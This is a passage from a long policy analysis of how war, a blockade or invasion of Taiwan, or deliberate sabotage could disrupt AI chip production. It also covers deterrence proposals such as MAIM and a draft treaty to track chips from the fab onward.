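Intel's new fab next door has done worse than the old one. Construction stopped in 2024, and in July 2026 the finance ministry cancelled a 1.3-billion-shekel grant, Globes' *Treasury cancels Intel grant* (2026) reports. Work has since resumed, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Intel возобновил работы по строительству нового завода в Кирьят-Гате* (2026). The war may have contributed to the delay, but Intel was short of money and also delayed or abandoned fabs in Ohio and Germany.

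Israel's government kept commercial fabs open during the war, even while the defence ministry was speeding up weapons production. Its experience is good evidence that a fab can cope with air-raid alerts and missing staff. But Israel had strong air defences, a working power grid and open ports, so it is a poor guide to a country that loses its electricity or imports.

### Weapons first, or AI chips first?

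A government at war might take fab capacity away from AI, as the War Production Board took factories away from cars. A long war uses up missiles and drones, which contain chips, and laws for giving them priority already exist. Chip engineers could also move to weapons programmes or into the army.

Military demand is less likely to hurt AI because the quantities are small. The Pentagon buys only about 1% to 2% of the world's chips, and most weapons use older kinds that fabs make on different production lines from AI processors. Even if armed forces needed 5% of the world's leading-edge wafers, fabs could divert them from phones and laptops. There is no similar non-AI supply of advanced packaging and HBM to divert, but few weapons need either unless they contain AI chips.

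American policy points towards protecting AI for military use. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended agreements with cloud companies that would give the Defense Department priority access to computing in a national emergency. This would get the military computing power much faster than ordering new chips. It could also delay commercial AI even if every fab were running normally, because the military would be using chips that companies had bought to train their own models.

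The effect would depend on how many chips the military wanted. An order for 100,000 Nvidia chips would equip a very large data centre, but on Epoch AI's estimates it would take less than 2% of Nvidia's output in 2026. In China, an order for the same number of Huawei chips would take about 7% of Huawei's output, and a larger share of the total computing power of that output if the military insisted on the best chips.

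China has the legal means and a motive to give the military first choice of chips. Its 2010 defence mobilisation law allows the state to requisition civilian resources and assign military production to companies. A 2019 defence white paper described warfare as moving towards "intelligentised" forms that rely on AI. In a war, Chinese AI companies would therefore probably lose chips to the military, while SMIC's advanced lines would be among the last factories the government would want to slow.

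South Korean and Taiwanese laws show more about what the two governments could do than about what they would choose. South Korea classes advanced memory as a national strategic technology, and a 2022 law allows the government to direct the supply of such products for a limited time in an emergency. Taiwan's mobilisation law provides for peacetime planning of how factories would support a war. Neither country appears to have published a ranking of AI chips against weapons. Taiwan's behaviour in the drought and its decision to absorb higher energy costs during the 2026 gas shortage are better evidence of what it would choose. Both governments also depend on American military support, which gives them a further reason to keep supplying American customers.

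On this evidence, a government at war is more likely to protect AI chip production and take a share of the finished chips than to cut production. A severe power shortage could change that. A priority rating can move an order to the front of the queue, but the fab still needs electricity to fill it, and in Texas the authorities gave the available power to homes and hospitals.

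## What would a blockade or invasion of Taiwan do to chip production?

A full blockade would stop most of Taiwan's fabs within about three to nine weeks for lack of electricity, and an invasion would probably stop them within days. A customs quarantine, in which Chinese officials inspect ships bound for the island, would delay supplies but probably leave the fabs running. Taiwan's government kept TSMC supplied through a drought and a gas shortage because trucks and ships could still bring replacements, but China could cut off those deliveries.

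### How much AI chip production is still in Taiwan?

Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 62%, based on 2024 capacity data. Most of the other 38% must be in Intel and Samsung fabs, which make few AI processors. The Casimir Pulaski Foundation's *180 kilometers that shape the global economy* gives the more common figure of about 90%.

The higher figure is closer for AI chips. TSMC makes nearly all AI chips produced outside China, and its only leading-edge fabs outside Taiwan are in Arizona. TSMC planned the first Arizona fab to produce about 20,000 wafers a month, a small part of its leading-edge capacity. Taiwan therefore probably still makes 80% to 90% of the world's AI processors, measured by computing power.

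Advanced packaging is harder to move. TSMC does 90% of it, almost all in Taiwan. Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Arizona-made wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, but the dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor, an American packaging company, planned to start production at its own Arizona plant in early 2028. Until a plant outside Taiwan can do this work in volume, a blockade would prevent Arizona's wafers from being turned into finished AI chips.

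AI servers depend on Taiwan too. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 suppliers there, and AMD uses Taiwanese companies for packaging and servers.

### A customs quarantine

*How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes two versions of a quarantine. China's coast guard would lead the operation, to show that China controls access to the island without sealing it off. In the milder version, new Chinese customs rules would require cargo ships and tankers to file declarations with Chinese authorities before entering Taiwan. Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said at CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that a quarantine is legally attractive because, unlike a blockade, it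 is not an act of war.

China has already practised parts of a blockade. In June 2026 its coast guard asked merchant ships near Taiwan for their origins and destinations, and claimed jurisdiction over them (Blanchard, *China Coast Guard harassing merchant ships*, 2026). Chinese state media said the patrol had inspected 198 vessels (MarineLink, *Taiwan Says Sovereignty Cannot be Violated*, 2026). By the end of November, China had publicised at least seven patrols east of Taiwan, and Taiwanese officials believed it was practising for a blockade (gCaptain, *Taiwan Condemns Post-election Chinese Coast Guard Patrol*, 2026).

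Finished chips are light and valuable and mostly leave Taiwan by air, so inspections at sea would barely affect exports. Natural gas would run short first, because Taiwan stores only about 12 days' worth. If inspections held up every gas tanker for the same length of time, the shortage would last

days without gas = days of delay − days in storage

If inspections delayed ships by two weeks, Taiwan would be without gas for two days. Tankers would then arrive at the usual rate, each two weeks late. Coal stocks last about 45 days, so they would not run out. Materials and spare parts would arrive late by sea but on time by air, and staff would have no reason to stay at home. The fabs could keep running as long as ships accepted the inspections.

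Shipping companies would probably accept China's quarantine rules. The experts interviewed for *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025), a CSIS study of a Chinese blockade, unanimously expected commercial lines to obey Chinese notices. Taiwan's government might not accept the rules. If it told ships to ignore them and China began seizing the ships, the quarantine would become a blockade.

### What happened in the blockade war games

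CSIS ran 26 war games, all set in 2028, in which China declares an exclusion zone around Taiwan and orders ships to stop at Chinese ports first. In 21 of them, CSIS staff fixed how much force each side would use and played 20 weekly turns. Each week, their models calculated how many merchant ships were available, how many got through, and how their cargo affected Taiwan's electricity, industry and households. The other five games covered only three to five weeks. In these, outside experts, including retired generals and admirals but no one from China, chose how far to escalate.

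The staff also calculated what would happen if nothing at all got through, which is the first row of this table.

| China's action | Response | Electricity as a share of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Total blockade | None | 73% from week 3, 24% from week 9 |
| Coast guard and militia board ships | Taiwan's forces stay in their own waters | Below 50% from week 9 |
| Coast guard and militia board ships | Taiwan's forces attack the boarders | 61% at worst; conditions normal by week 14 |
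| Submarines and mines | Taiwan's forces stay in their own waters | About 30% from week 8 |
| Submarines and mines | Taiwan's forces fight back alone | About 80% for six weeks, a third by week 10 |
| Submarines and mines | US forces fight inside the zone | About normal |
| Open attacks on convoys | US forces escort the convoys | 35% at worst, about 100% by week 20 |

In a wargame in which Taiwan didn't fight back, China's coast guard and militia were enough to starve it of fuel, and only 13% of merchant voyages got through. A blockade can also work without many seizures, because most shipping contracts contain a clause that cancels insurance in the area if major powers start fighting. Cancian estimates that commercial insurance stops being workable once losses reach a high single-digit percentage. Taiwan would then need its own ships, and it was expected to have only two gas tankers under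 its flag in 2028.

The games assume that Taiwan protects its chipmakers from power cuts. Chipmakers keep their full supply until the country's electricity falls to about 40% of normal, when their supply falls by 44%. When the country's electricity falls to 20% of normal, they get 8% of their usual power and nearly all production stops. In a total blockade, fabs would therefore keep running normally after the gas ran out but close in week 9, when the coal ran out.

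Preparation changed this date by weeks. With rationing plans already in place and two extra weeks of fuel, chip production halved in week 12 and most of the economy shut down in week 18. In a third version, where Taiwan had more gas-fired power, less coal and no nuclear plants, severe cuts began in week 3 and most activity stopped in week 7.

Taiwan has since moved towards the third version. The main calculation included power from its last nuclear reactor, which closed in May 2025. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) expects that cutting gas imports to almost nothing would halve the capacity of Taiwan's grid and force the government to choose who gets power. On that estimate, the fabs would be close to losing power in week 3. In Domino Theory's *How Long Taiwan Can Keep Its Lights On*, an adviser to an opposition lawmaker gives Taiwan less than a month, while another expert expects reserves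 to last at least 40 days.

If a blockade or invasion reduced Taiwan's power supply, chip output would probably fall by a larger percentage than the power supply. A fab uses much of its electricity to keep the air in its clean rooms pure and at a constant temperature, and this takes nearly as much power when the fab makes fewer chips. Halving a fab's power could therefore stop almost all of its production.

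American help kept the electricity on in most of the games, but losses were heavy. When China openly attacked convoys, Taiwan and the United States each lost more than 100 merchant ships, and together they lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships. Two of the five free games escalated until American missiles hit mainland China and Chinese missiles hit Guam and Japan.

### Could chips still leave by air?

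Electricity is the main constraint on chip production only if aircraft can still fly. Cancian thinks Taiwan could keep making chips during a naval blockade because the essential raw materials are neither heavy nor bulky. Finished chips would have to leave by air, and dangerous chemicals and gases would have to arrive by air, in military aircraft or in civilian aircraft with special permission.

In Bloomberg Economics' scenario, the blockade also covers air traffic. China might order planes to declare their cargo or land in China for inspection. Exports would then stop on the first day, while the fabs still had fuel and materials. Customers outside Taiwan could not draw on the ten-week supply of chips in packaging and testing, because most of those chips would be stuck on the island too. Bloomberg expects customers' stocks to run out within weeks.

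Closing Taiwan's airspace would also weaken the case for giving fabs priority for electricity. Taiwan protected chipmakers in the 2021 drought for the sake of their exports. If the chips could not leave, running the fabs would take electricity from homes and hospitals and bring in no export income until the blockade ended. The government would have good reason to shut fabs down early and in an orderly way, which would also make them easier to restart.

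Maintenance would become a problem more slowly. Foreign equipment makers have service engineers in Taiwan, but many spare parts come from abroad. The CSIS team expects repairs and parts taken from other machines to keep some equipment in Taiwan running for long periods. This would be harder with chipmaking tools, which need precise, specialised parts. However, most fabs would probably run out of power while they still had working machines.

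If the fabs survived a blockade undamaged, they could start to recover once it ended. If they had stood idle, Bloomberg thinks exports could take months to resume.

### Invasion

An invasion would first disrupt staffing and electricity. Bloomberg Economics expects China to begin with a large wave of missile strikes, probably alongside cyberattacks or cuts to undersea cables that would disrupt the fabs' utilities. Engineers might be unwilling or unable to go to work, unlike Intel's staff in Israel. China would probably also blockade the island, stopping deliveries of fuel and materials. Fabs could be damaged accidentally, because many military targets are close to industrial areas, or deliberately by either side.

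A successful defence of Taiwan would not protect chip production. In 24 runs of CSIS's invasion war game, *The First Battle of the Next War*, China usually failed to conquer the island, but Taiwan's economy was devastated. American intervention would make a Taiwanese victory more likely but also lengthen the war, so fabs might stay closed longer in the cases where Taiwan survived as a democracy. Bloomberg considers it plausible that the fighting would last a few months.

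War could also cut off South Korea's high-bandwidth memory, and even fabs in Arizona with their own packaging would then struggle to make AI chips. In a 2024 estimate, reprinted by The Columbian as *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, Bloomberg's economists assumed that the output of advanced electronics would fall by 60% in a blockade and 85% in a war. The war figure is higher because war would also severely limit access to South Korean production.

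### What would it cost?

Bloomberg's newer estimate covers a year of each case. The mildest of its three crises resembles a quarantine because China tries to control the waters around Taiwan.

| Case | Shock to industry | World GDP | Taiwan | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened tension | Small loss of Taiwanese trade | −0.2% | – | −0.6% | −0.2% |
| Blockade | Output of advanced electronics falls 60%; other chip-using industries, 30% | −5.3% | −12.5% | −8.9% | −3.2% |
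| War between the United States and China | The same industries fall 75% and 65% outside China; chip shortfall of 30% inside it | −9.6% | −40% | −11% | −6.6% |

The war would cost $10.6 trillion in its first year. At the same ratio, the blockade would cost about $5.9 trillion. The 2024 version gave round figures of $10 trillion for the war and $5 trillion for the blockade, according to MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024). In 2022, the Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimated that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, including up to $1.6 trillion from companies that need Taiwanese chips. Rhodium's estimate is lower partly because it leaves out sanctions and any military response.

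Bloomberg doesn't say how much of its total is due to chips, but its assumptions give a rough answer. Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3% of the world's output (by coincidence, the same figure as the total loss in a blockade). The direct loss is

share of output that uses chips × fall in that output

In a blockade costing 5.3% of world GDP, the direct effect of missing chips accounts for roughly 30% to 60% of the cost, or 1.6% to 3.2% of world GDP. In a war, it accounts for at most 4 percentage points of the 9.6% loss, because disrupted shipping, sanctions and financial panic cause much more of the damage. Chip shortages also cause some of the remaining losses indirectly, as when steelmakers lose orders from car factories that have no chips.

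These totals depend heavily on two assumptions. Bloomberg assumes that output falls in proportion to the supply of chips, so a car that lacks a chip doesn't get built. Stockpiles and substitutes would reduce the loss, but if every industry that uses chips stopped completely, a war would cost more than 15% of world GDP. Bloomberg also assumes that the blockade and the war each last a year, to make them easier to compare, though it expects a real blockade to end much sooner.

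GDP is also a poor measure of the damage to AI. Car and phone makers account for far more of today's output than AI laboratories do, so an economic model can show a huge loss without showing any delay in AI. The estimates probably understate the financial damage, since American share prices and investment now depend on AI, and Bloomberg warns that a crash could add to its figures. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) compares such a crisis with the Gulf war, which cut off oil, gas and fertiliser but not chips.

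### How likely is it?

American intelligence agencies concluded in their annual threat assessment of March 2026 that China's leaders had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification. They also thought that Chinese officials recognised a high risk of failure, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026).

The Washington Times (2026) criticised the assessment for minimising the threat. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had sounded more alarmed, saying that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027 (Air Force Times). The assessment and the Pentagon's statement are compatible, because a government can prepare for a war it has no plan to start.

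Experts mostly consider pressure short of war more likely than war. CSIS judged in 2024 that a quarantine was more likely in the near term than a blockade or an invasion. In a survey it published that January, most American and Taiwanese experts thought China could carry out a quarantine or a blockade, but only about a quarter of the Americans and a sixth of the Taiwanese thought it could carry out an amphibious invasion. After its own war games, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute similarly argued in The Strategist's *The Taiwan scenarios 1* that President Xi probably prefers to wear Taiwan down gradually, and would try to stay below the threshold of war even if he wanted faster results. According to The Strategist, a quarantine would do little harm to China's own trade, whereas a blockade could scare ships away from Chinese ports.

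Sandia National Laboratories' *U.S. Extended Deterrence and China's Gray Zone Tactics Against Taiwan* (2026) finds that recent Chinese military drills treat landings as one part of a larger blockade operation. Taiwan has prepared better for an invasion than for slower kinds of pressure, which makes invasion less attractive to China.

This ranking is reassuring for chip production only if a quarantine does not escalate, and the war games suggest that it might. Taiwan could defeat a boarding campaign only by attacking Chinese ships, and China would then have to back down or send its navy.

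Xi and President Trump discussed Taiwan at both of the year's summits in China. ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) reports that in Beijing in May, Xi warned Trump that the two countries could "come into conflict" if the United States handled Taiwan improperly. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the United States to do the right thing and avoid major disruptions to relations. Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, according to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Earlier American governments used the same wording, so the remark was not a concession. Taiwan has more reason to worry about Trump's handling of arms sales. The White House has held up a $14 billion package that Congress approved in January, and Trump has called it a "negotiating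 chip".

### Does Beijing want the chips?

China probably doesn't want Taiwan's chip factories enough to go to war for them. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that Chinese leaders wanted Taiwan long before advanced AI existed, as part of what they call national rejuvenation, and that Xi has tied his legacy to it. Chinese regulators are also considering a ban on local companies using foreign foundries such as TSMC for advanced chips, which they would have little reason to do if the government planned to seize TSMC for its AI industry.

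This weakens one version of the silicon shield, the claim that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from attack. China won't hold back merely to preserve fabs that it doesn't especially want. But the fabs can still deter an attack by making it expensive. Bloomberg estimates that a blockade would cost China 8.9% of its GDP, nearly three times the percentage the US would lose, and that much of China's loss would come from missing chips. This deterrent will weaken as China replaces Taiwanese chips with its own.

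AI could also give China a reason to act besides owning the fabs. A long stoppage in Taiwan would cut off most new American AI chips while SMIC kept making Huawei's. If Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to gain a decisive lead in AI, they might see the loss of Taiwan's chips as a benefit of a blockade as well as a drawback. Nothing they have said publicly about Taiwan suggests they think this way now.

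## Would a government destroy or disable fabs on purpose?

A government might destroy or disable fabs to keep an invader from using them, to hold back a rival's AI, or to enforce a limit on AI development. The most likely case is a war over Taiwan that starts for other reasons, in which one side destroys or disables the fabs rather than leave them to the enemy. A strike meant mainly to delay AI would risk a war between great powers and leave the rival with all the chips it already owned.

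### Taiwan's threat to its own fabs

In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded. They doubted that the prospect of war with the United States would deter China for much longer. A Chinese analyst with naval contacts had told them that China's armed forces aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. Even if Taiwan could not convince Chinese leaders that an invasion would fail, it might convince them that success would leave China worse off. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, which works by making an attack likely to fail.

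Chinese fabs made only 6% of the chips China used in 2020, so McKinney and Harris expected the loss of TSMC to paralyse China's high-tech industries in the middle of a war. They combined the threat to destroy TSMC's fabs with others, including sanctions and armed resistance, and thought none would be enough alone. They also wanted the United States to reassure China that it would not support Taiwanese independence.

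It is hard to make China believe the threat, because once an invasion has begun, the threat has failed, and carrying it out would ruin Taiwan's most valuable industry without saving the island. McKinney and Harris suggested both a mechanism that would act automatically in an invasion and public promises by Taiwan's leaders never to let the fabs fall into enemy hands. An automatic mechanism would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could set it off, and it would destroy the fabs even if Taiwan went on to win the war.

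Their precedent is Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to wreck its own iron mines if Germany invaded. Germany never invaded, but Sweden also sold it ore for most of the war, so an invasion would have put that supply at risk. The United States has been cutting China off from Taiwan's best chips, which gives China less to lose and weakens a threat to destroy Taiwan's fabs.

*Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) describes how governments reacted to the proposal. China's Taiwan Affairs Office published a long rebuttal, and sources linked to China spread the claim that the United States planned to blow up TSMC, usually without mentioning that the proposal was to do so in response to an invasion. Taiwan's defence minister said in May 2023 that Taiwan would not let the United States destroy the fabs. Its security chief had already argued that nobody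 needed to destroy them, because China could not run them without foreign supplies.

Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, told Semafor in March 2023 that the United States and its allies would never let TSMC's factories fall into Chinese hands. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, objected that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year.

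Most of that cost would come anyway, because an invasion would probably stop the fabs within days. Destroying them would matter more after the fighting, when undamaged fabs might have restarted. Taiwan's people would lose the most, whoever governed them by then.

McKinney thinks the security chief's argument almost encourages China to take the fabs. Chinese engineers might eventually learn to run them, as they learned to make advanced chips with older lithography machines. That is plausible over many years, but they would be trying to replace the whole foreign supply chain at once while working with the world's most complicated machines.

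The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* makes two objections to *Broken Nest*. The first is that Taiwan would need chips to build missiles during the war. This is fairly weak, since most weapons use older chips than the ones that make TSMC valuable. The second is that losing the industry could hurt Taiwan more than China. This is harder to answer because, as the article points out, a signal that harms the sender isn't necessarily effective.

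The same article favors threatening China with a chip embargo instead. McKinney's later essay explains that this conflicts with *Broken Nest* because China cannot lose in a war the chips that the United States already withholds in peacetime. Since 2021, China has been learning to manage without TSMC's best processes.

The threat also works only if Chinese leaders care about the fabs. McKinney notes that Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist, called in June 2022 for China to seize TSMC. Chen's statement is evidence that the idea circulates in China, but not that the government supports it.

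### Switching the machines off

Disabling the machines would be a less drastic way to deny them to an invader. ASML and TSMC can both do this, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Japan Times (2024). The Bangkok Post's version says ASML can shut down its EUV machines remotely. Unnamed sources said the company had reassured the Dutch government that it could do this, and that the Netherlands had simulated an invasion to assess the risks.

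ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry all declined to comment. The article also quotes Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, who had told CNN that an invasion would leave the factories "non-operable". Liu was explaining how much the fabs rely on foreign materials, parts and software, so his remark is weak evidence that a remote switch exists.

McKinney prefers having ASML disable the machines remotely to physical destruction. ASML could disable them almost simultaneously, with less risk of an accident, and the threat would no longer depend on Taiwan's willingness to harm itself. But the Dutch government and ASML would have to act quickly in a war between larger powers, and China might cut Taiwan's internet cables first. ASML could presumably also switch the machines back on, which would give China a reason to bargain for them after a conquest. McKinney argues elsewhere in the essay that the deterrent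 is strongest when the loss is permanent.

Remotely disabling EUV machines during an invasion would add little to the immediate loss of AI chips. Bloomberg's sources said that EUV machines soon stop working without ASML's spare parts, and an invasion would cut off those parts, along with electricity and staff. Disabling the machines would mainly make it harder for China to restart the fabs later. Apart from Chinese retaliation, it would do the Netherlands little harm beyond that already caused by the war.

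### Would China attack the fabs to stop American AI?

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) describes a different motive for destroying fabs. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage from AI, they could take control of Taiwan and cut off American companies' chips at the same time.

The two analysts think an attack on Taiwan will do less to slow American AI once TSMC's plants in Arizona can supply American companies without Taiwan's help. They do not expect meaningful independence before 2030. New fabs in Arizona would make Taiwan safer from this kind of attack in the long run, but while they are under construction they give China a reason to attack sooner.

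The technology analyst Ben Thompson made a similar argument in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* in February 2025. He argued that China has had good reason to wait because its military and industrial position improves every year, but that waiting would become dangerous if the United States were developing militarily important AI and China could not. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, from January 2026, adds that China could put TSMC out of operation without invading Taiwan.

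An attack for this reason would make sense to Chinese leaders only if they believed several things at once:

- The United States is close to an AI advantage that China could not survive or reverse.
- New chips from Taiwan are essential to that advantage.
- China cannot catch up by building its own chips, copying American models or stealing them.
- The American response would do less harm than losing the race.

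There is little public evidence that China's leaders believe human-level AI is imminent. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say it is debatable whether Xi does, and note that China has focused on applying AI in areas such as robotics. They list other reasons for Xi not to move against Taiwan, including a weak economy and doubts about the army's readiness, and they expect politics to matter more than AI in any such decision.

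An attacker would also have a timing problem, because destroying fabs stops the production of new chips but doesn't affect those already in American data centres. An attack would delay American AI most if it came years before the breakthrough, when Chinese leaders would have the least reason to expect one. By the time they were convinced a breakthrough was coming, American companies might already have enough chips to achieve it.

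A formula from game theory helps to show how large the prize would have to be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates when a nuclear first strike is worth the risk:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here V is the smallest gain that would justify the strike, π is the chance that it disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the cost of the attempt. Destroying Taiwan's fabs would not disarm the United States, so China could face retaliation even if the attack succeeded. The formula then becomes

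V = (I + D) / π

If I is 10, D is 100 and the chance of success is one half, the gain must exceed 120 for the nuclear strike and 220 for the attack on fabs. Retaliation for an attack on fabs would probably be milder than nuclear retaliation, so the real gap may be smaller or even reversed. Beliefs about AI also matter, because a government that expected defeat in the AI race to end its rule might accept almost any loss.

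In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that a preventive war over advanced AI is unlikely. They think a country is more likely to start one to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent a rival's monopoly. By that reasoning, Chinese fabs would be a possible target for a United States that was already ahead. But the United States can slow those fabs through export controls, at a small fraction of the cost of attacking them.

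AI could affect a war over Taiwan without being the reason for it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Once at war, China would already face most of the consequences of attacking Taiwan. Destroying the fabs would then do China much less additional harm than a separate attack in peacetime, so Chinese leaders worried about American AI would have less reason to spare them.

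### Does the silicon shield still work?

The silicon shield is the idea that China's dependence on Taiwan's chips deters an invasion and that American dependence guarantees American protection. Taiwan's leaders sometimes make both claims, according to Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024). Thompson accepts that the shield once restrained China but thinks export controls have weakened it. He would let Chinese companies buy from TSMC and Nvidia again, while tightening the ban on chipmaking equipment so that they cannot easily supply themselves.

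Thompson admits that this would unleash Chinese AI, which American policy has tried to prevent. China might also reject the offer. Its regulators are considering a ban on foreign foundries, which suggests that they see dependence on TSMC as a danger.

In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) use their own study of trade and conflict to partly defend the shield argument. They find that trade still deters military conflict, but that the kind of goods traded matters more than the amount. Russia invaded Ukraine despite its large energy trade with Europe because it could sell its oil and gas elsewhere. Countries have more to lose when they depend on a chokepoint that nobody can replace.

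On this view, TSMC's dependence on foreign suppliers protects Taiwan. If TSMC could make chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, China could profit by capturing it. But the fabs need Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, so they would probably stop working after a conquest.

This is a good argument against invading Taiwan to obtain chips. It does not refute Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, because a government that wanted to deprive the United States of chips would be content for the fabs to stop. Losing chips for its own cars, phones and other electronics might deter such a government, but that loss shrinks as Chinese fabs improve. Pham and Scholten themselves cite the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue, and export controls give Chinese leaders reason to expect it to end.

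It is also uncertain whether the United States would fight for the fabs. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues that protecting them cannot justify war with China. TSMC is investing about $250 billion in ten American plants, and Goldstein worries that the investment could look like a bribe for American protection. If Chinese leaders thought Washington agreed that protecting the fabs could not justify war, they would expect a weaker response to an attack.

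### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists hope the threat of sabotage could prevent an AI race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang predicted that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Each would threaten to disable a rival's project before it succeeded. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threatened actions would escalate from covert interference to open attack, giving the rival chances to stop.

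MAIM is mainly a proposal about data centres and AI projects, and fabs are a minor part of it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the destruction of chip supply chains among the most extreme steps.

Fabs would be a poor target for a last-minute attack, because an AI project near completion would already have its chips. The attack would do much more harm to bystanders, since the same fabs make chips for phones, laptops and ordinary servers. It would also hit Taiwan, which might have no part in the dispute.

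The United States would also be more vulnerable than China. China could threaten fabs that supply nearly all American AI chips. The Chinese fabs that the United States could threaten supply only a few percent as much computing power. The United States could not threaten TSMC without threatening its own AI industry.

### Would the threat work?

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. A threat needs a line that the rival cannot avoid crossing, that others can monitor, and that everyone understands. The threatening state must be able and willing to act. The harm to the rival must outweigh what it gains by crossing the line, and the rival must take that harm into account in its decisions.

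Hendrycks suggested drawing the line at AI systems that do AI research without human help. Abecassis objects that companies approach this point gradually, so no single step would clearly justify an attack, and that the final stage might go too fast for anyone to respond. Sabotage might also delay a project without stopping it. In the war games that Abecassis describes, the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI work, and both continued more slowly.

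Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give governments months or years to respond, and that vague red lines can also deter. The United States has not said exactly which cyberattacks it would answer with force, yet no rival has shut down its power grid. They also think threats would be useful even if they failed to stop a project, because the rival would have to divert money from research to protection.

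RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a country loses about the same thing by stopping its project to avoid sabotage as it would if the project were sabotaged. It may therefore decide to continue and risk sabotage. The threat is stronger if sabotage would also bring wider conflict, but carrying it out is then more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became hard to sabotage covertly, MAIM would rest only on threats of open military attack and become unstable.

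*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* adds that nuclear deterrence relies on the victim's ability to strike back, which a country that had lost the AI race would lack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs no retaliation because it relies on stopping the project beforehand. That is a fair reply, but a state that acts too late gets no second chance, so it may attack early on poor intelligence.

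Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives rough probabilities for the case in which China tries to stop the United States. There is a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, there is a 60% chance that it will act and delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Together these give

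0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney treats this 25% as the chance that MAIM delays AI by six months or more. But by Delaney's definitions, the delay needs only the first two steps, so the chance is 42%. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and none of the attacks Delaney lists is on a fab. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an earlier critique that Delaney co-wrote with Wildeford, was more sceptical, partly because China and the United States seemed too close in AI for either to gain a decisive lead.

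The American government has no declared policy of this kind. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy a significant gap, and gives sanctions and diplomatic penalties as examples of suitable responses to an attack on American AI. Other strategists would avoid threatening rival projects. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint and reassurance. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want the United States to make itself resilient to advanced AI without trying to slow anyone's progress.

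Abecassis suggests moving the line much earlier, to the fabrication of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Fabs are much easier to watch than research, and a threat against them would have years to take effect. The earlier line would mean losing some of the benefits of advanced AI. A government would also have to accept the same limit itself first, since it could hardly threaten other countries' fabs for making AI chips while its own companies kept buying them.

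## Could governments agree to limit AI chip production?

Governments could probably verify a limit on AI chip production, because so few factories can make the chips. No government has proposed one, but researchers have. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the most detailed proposal, a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence until someone can build it safely. They think that might take decades.

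The treaty would mainly limit training. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a new model, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a data centre open to inspectors. These rules would fail if new chips could reach secret data centres, so Article VI extends the monitoring to the fabs.

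### Following each chip from the fab

Under Article VI, a technical body would track every new AI chip from the fab through testing, packaging and assembly to a declared data centre. It would also monitor production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Plants that accepted monitoring could keep making AI chips, but any plant the body could not monitor would have to stop until monitoring was possible.

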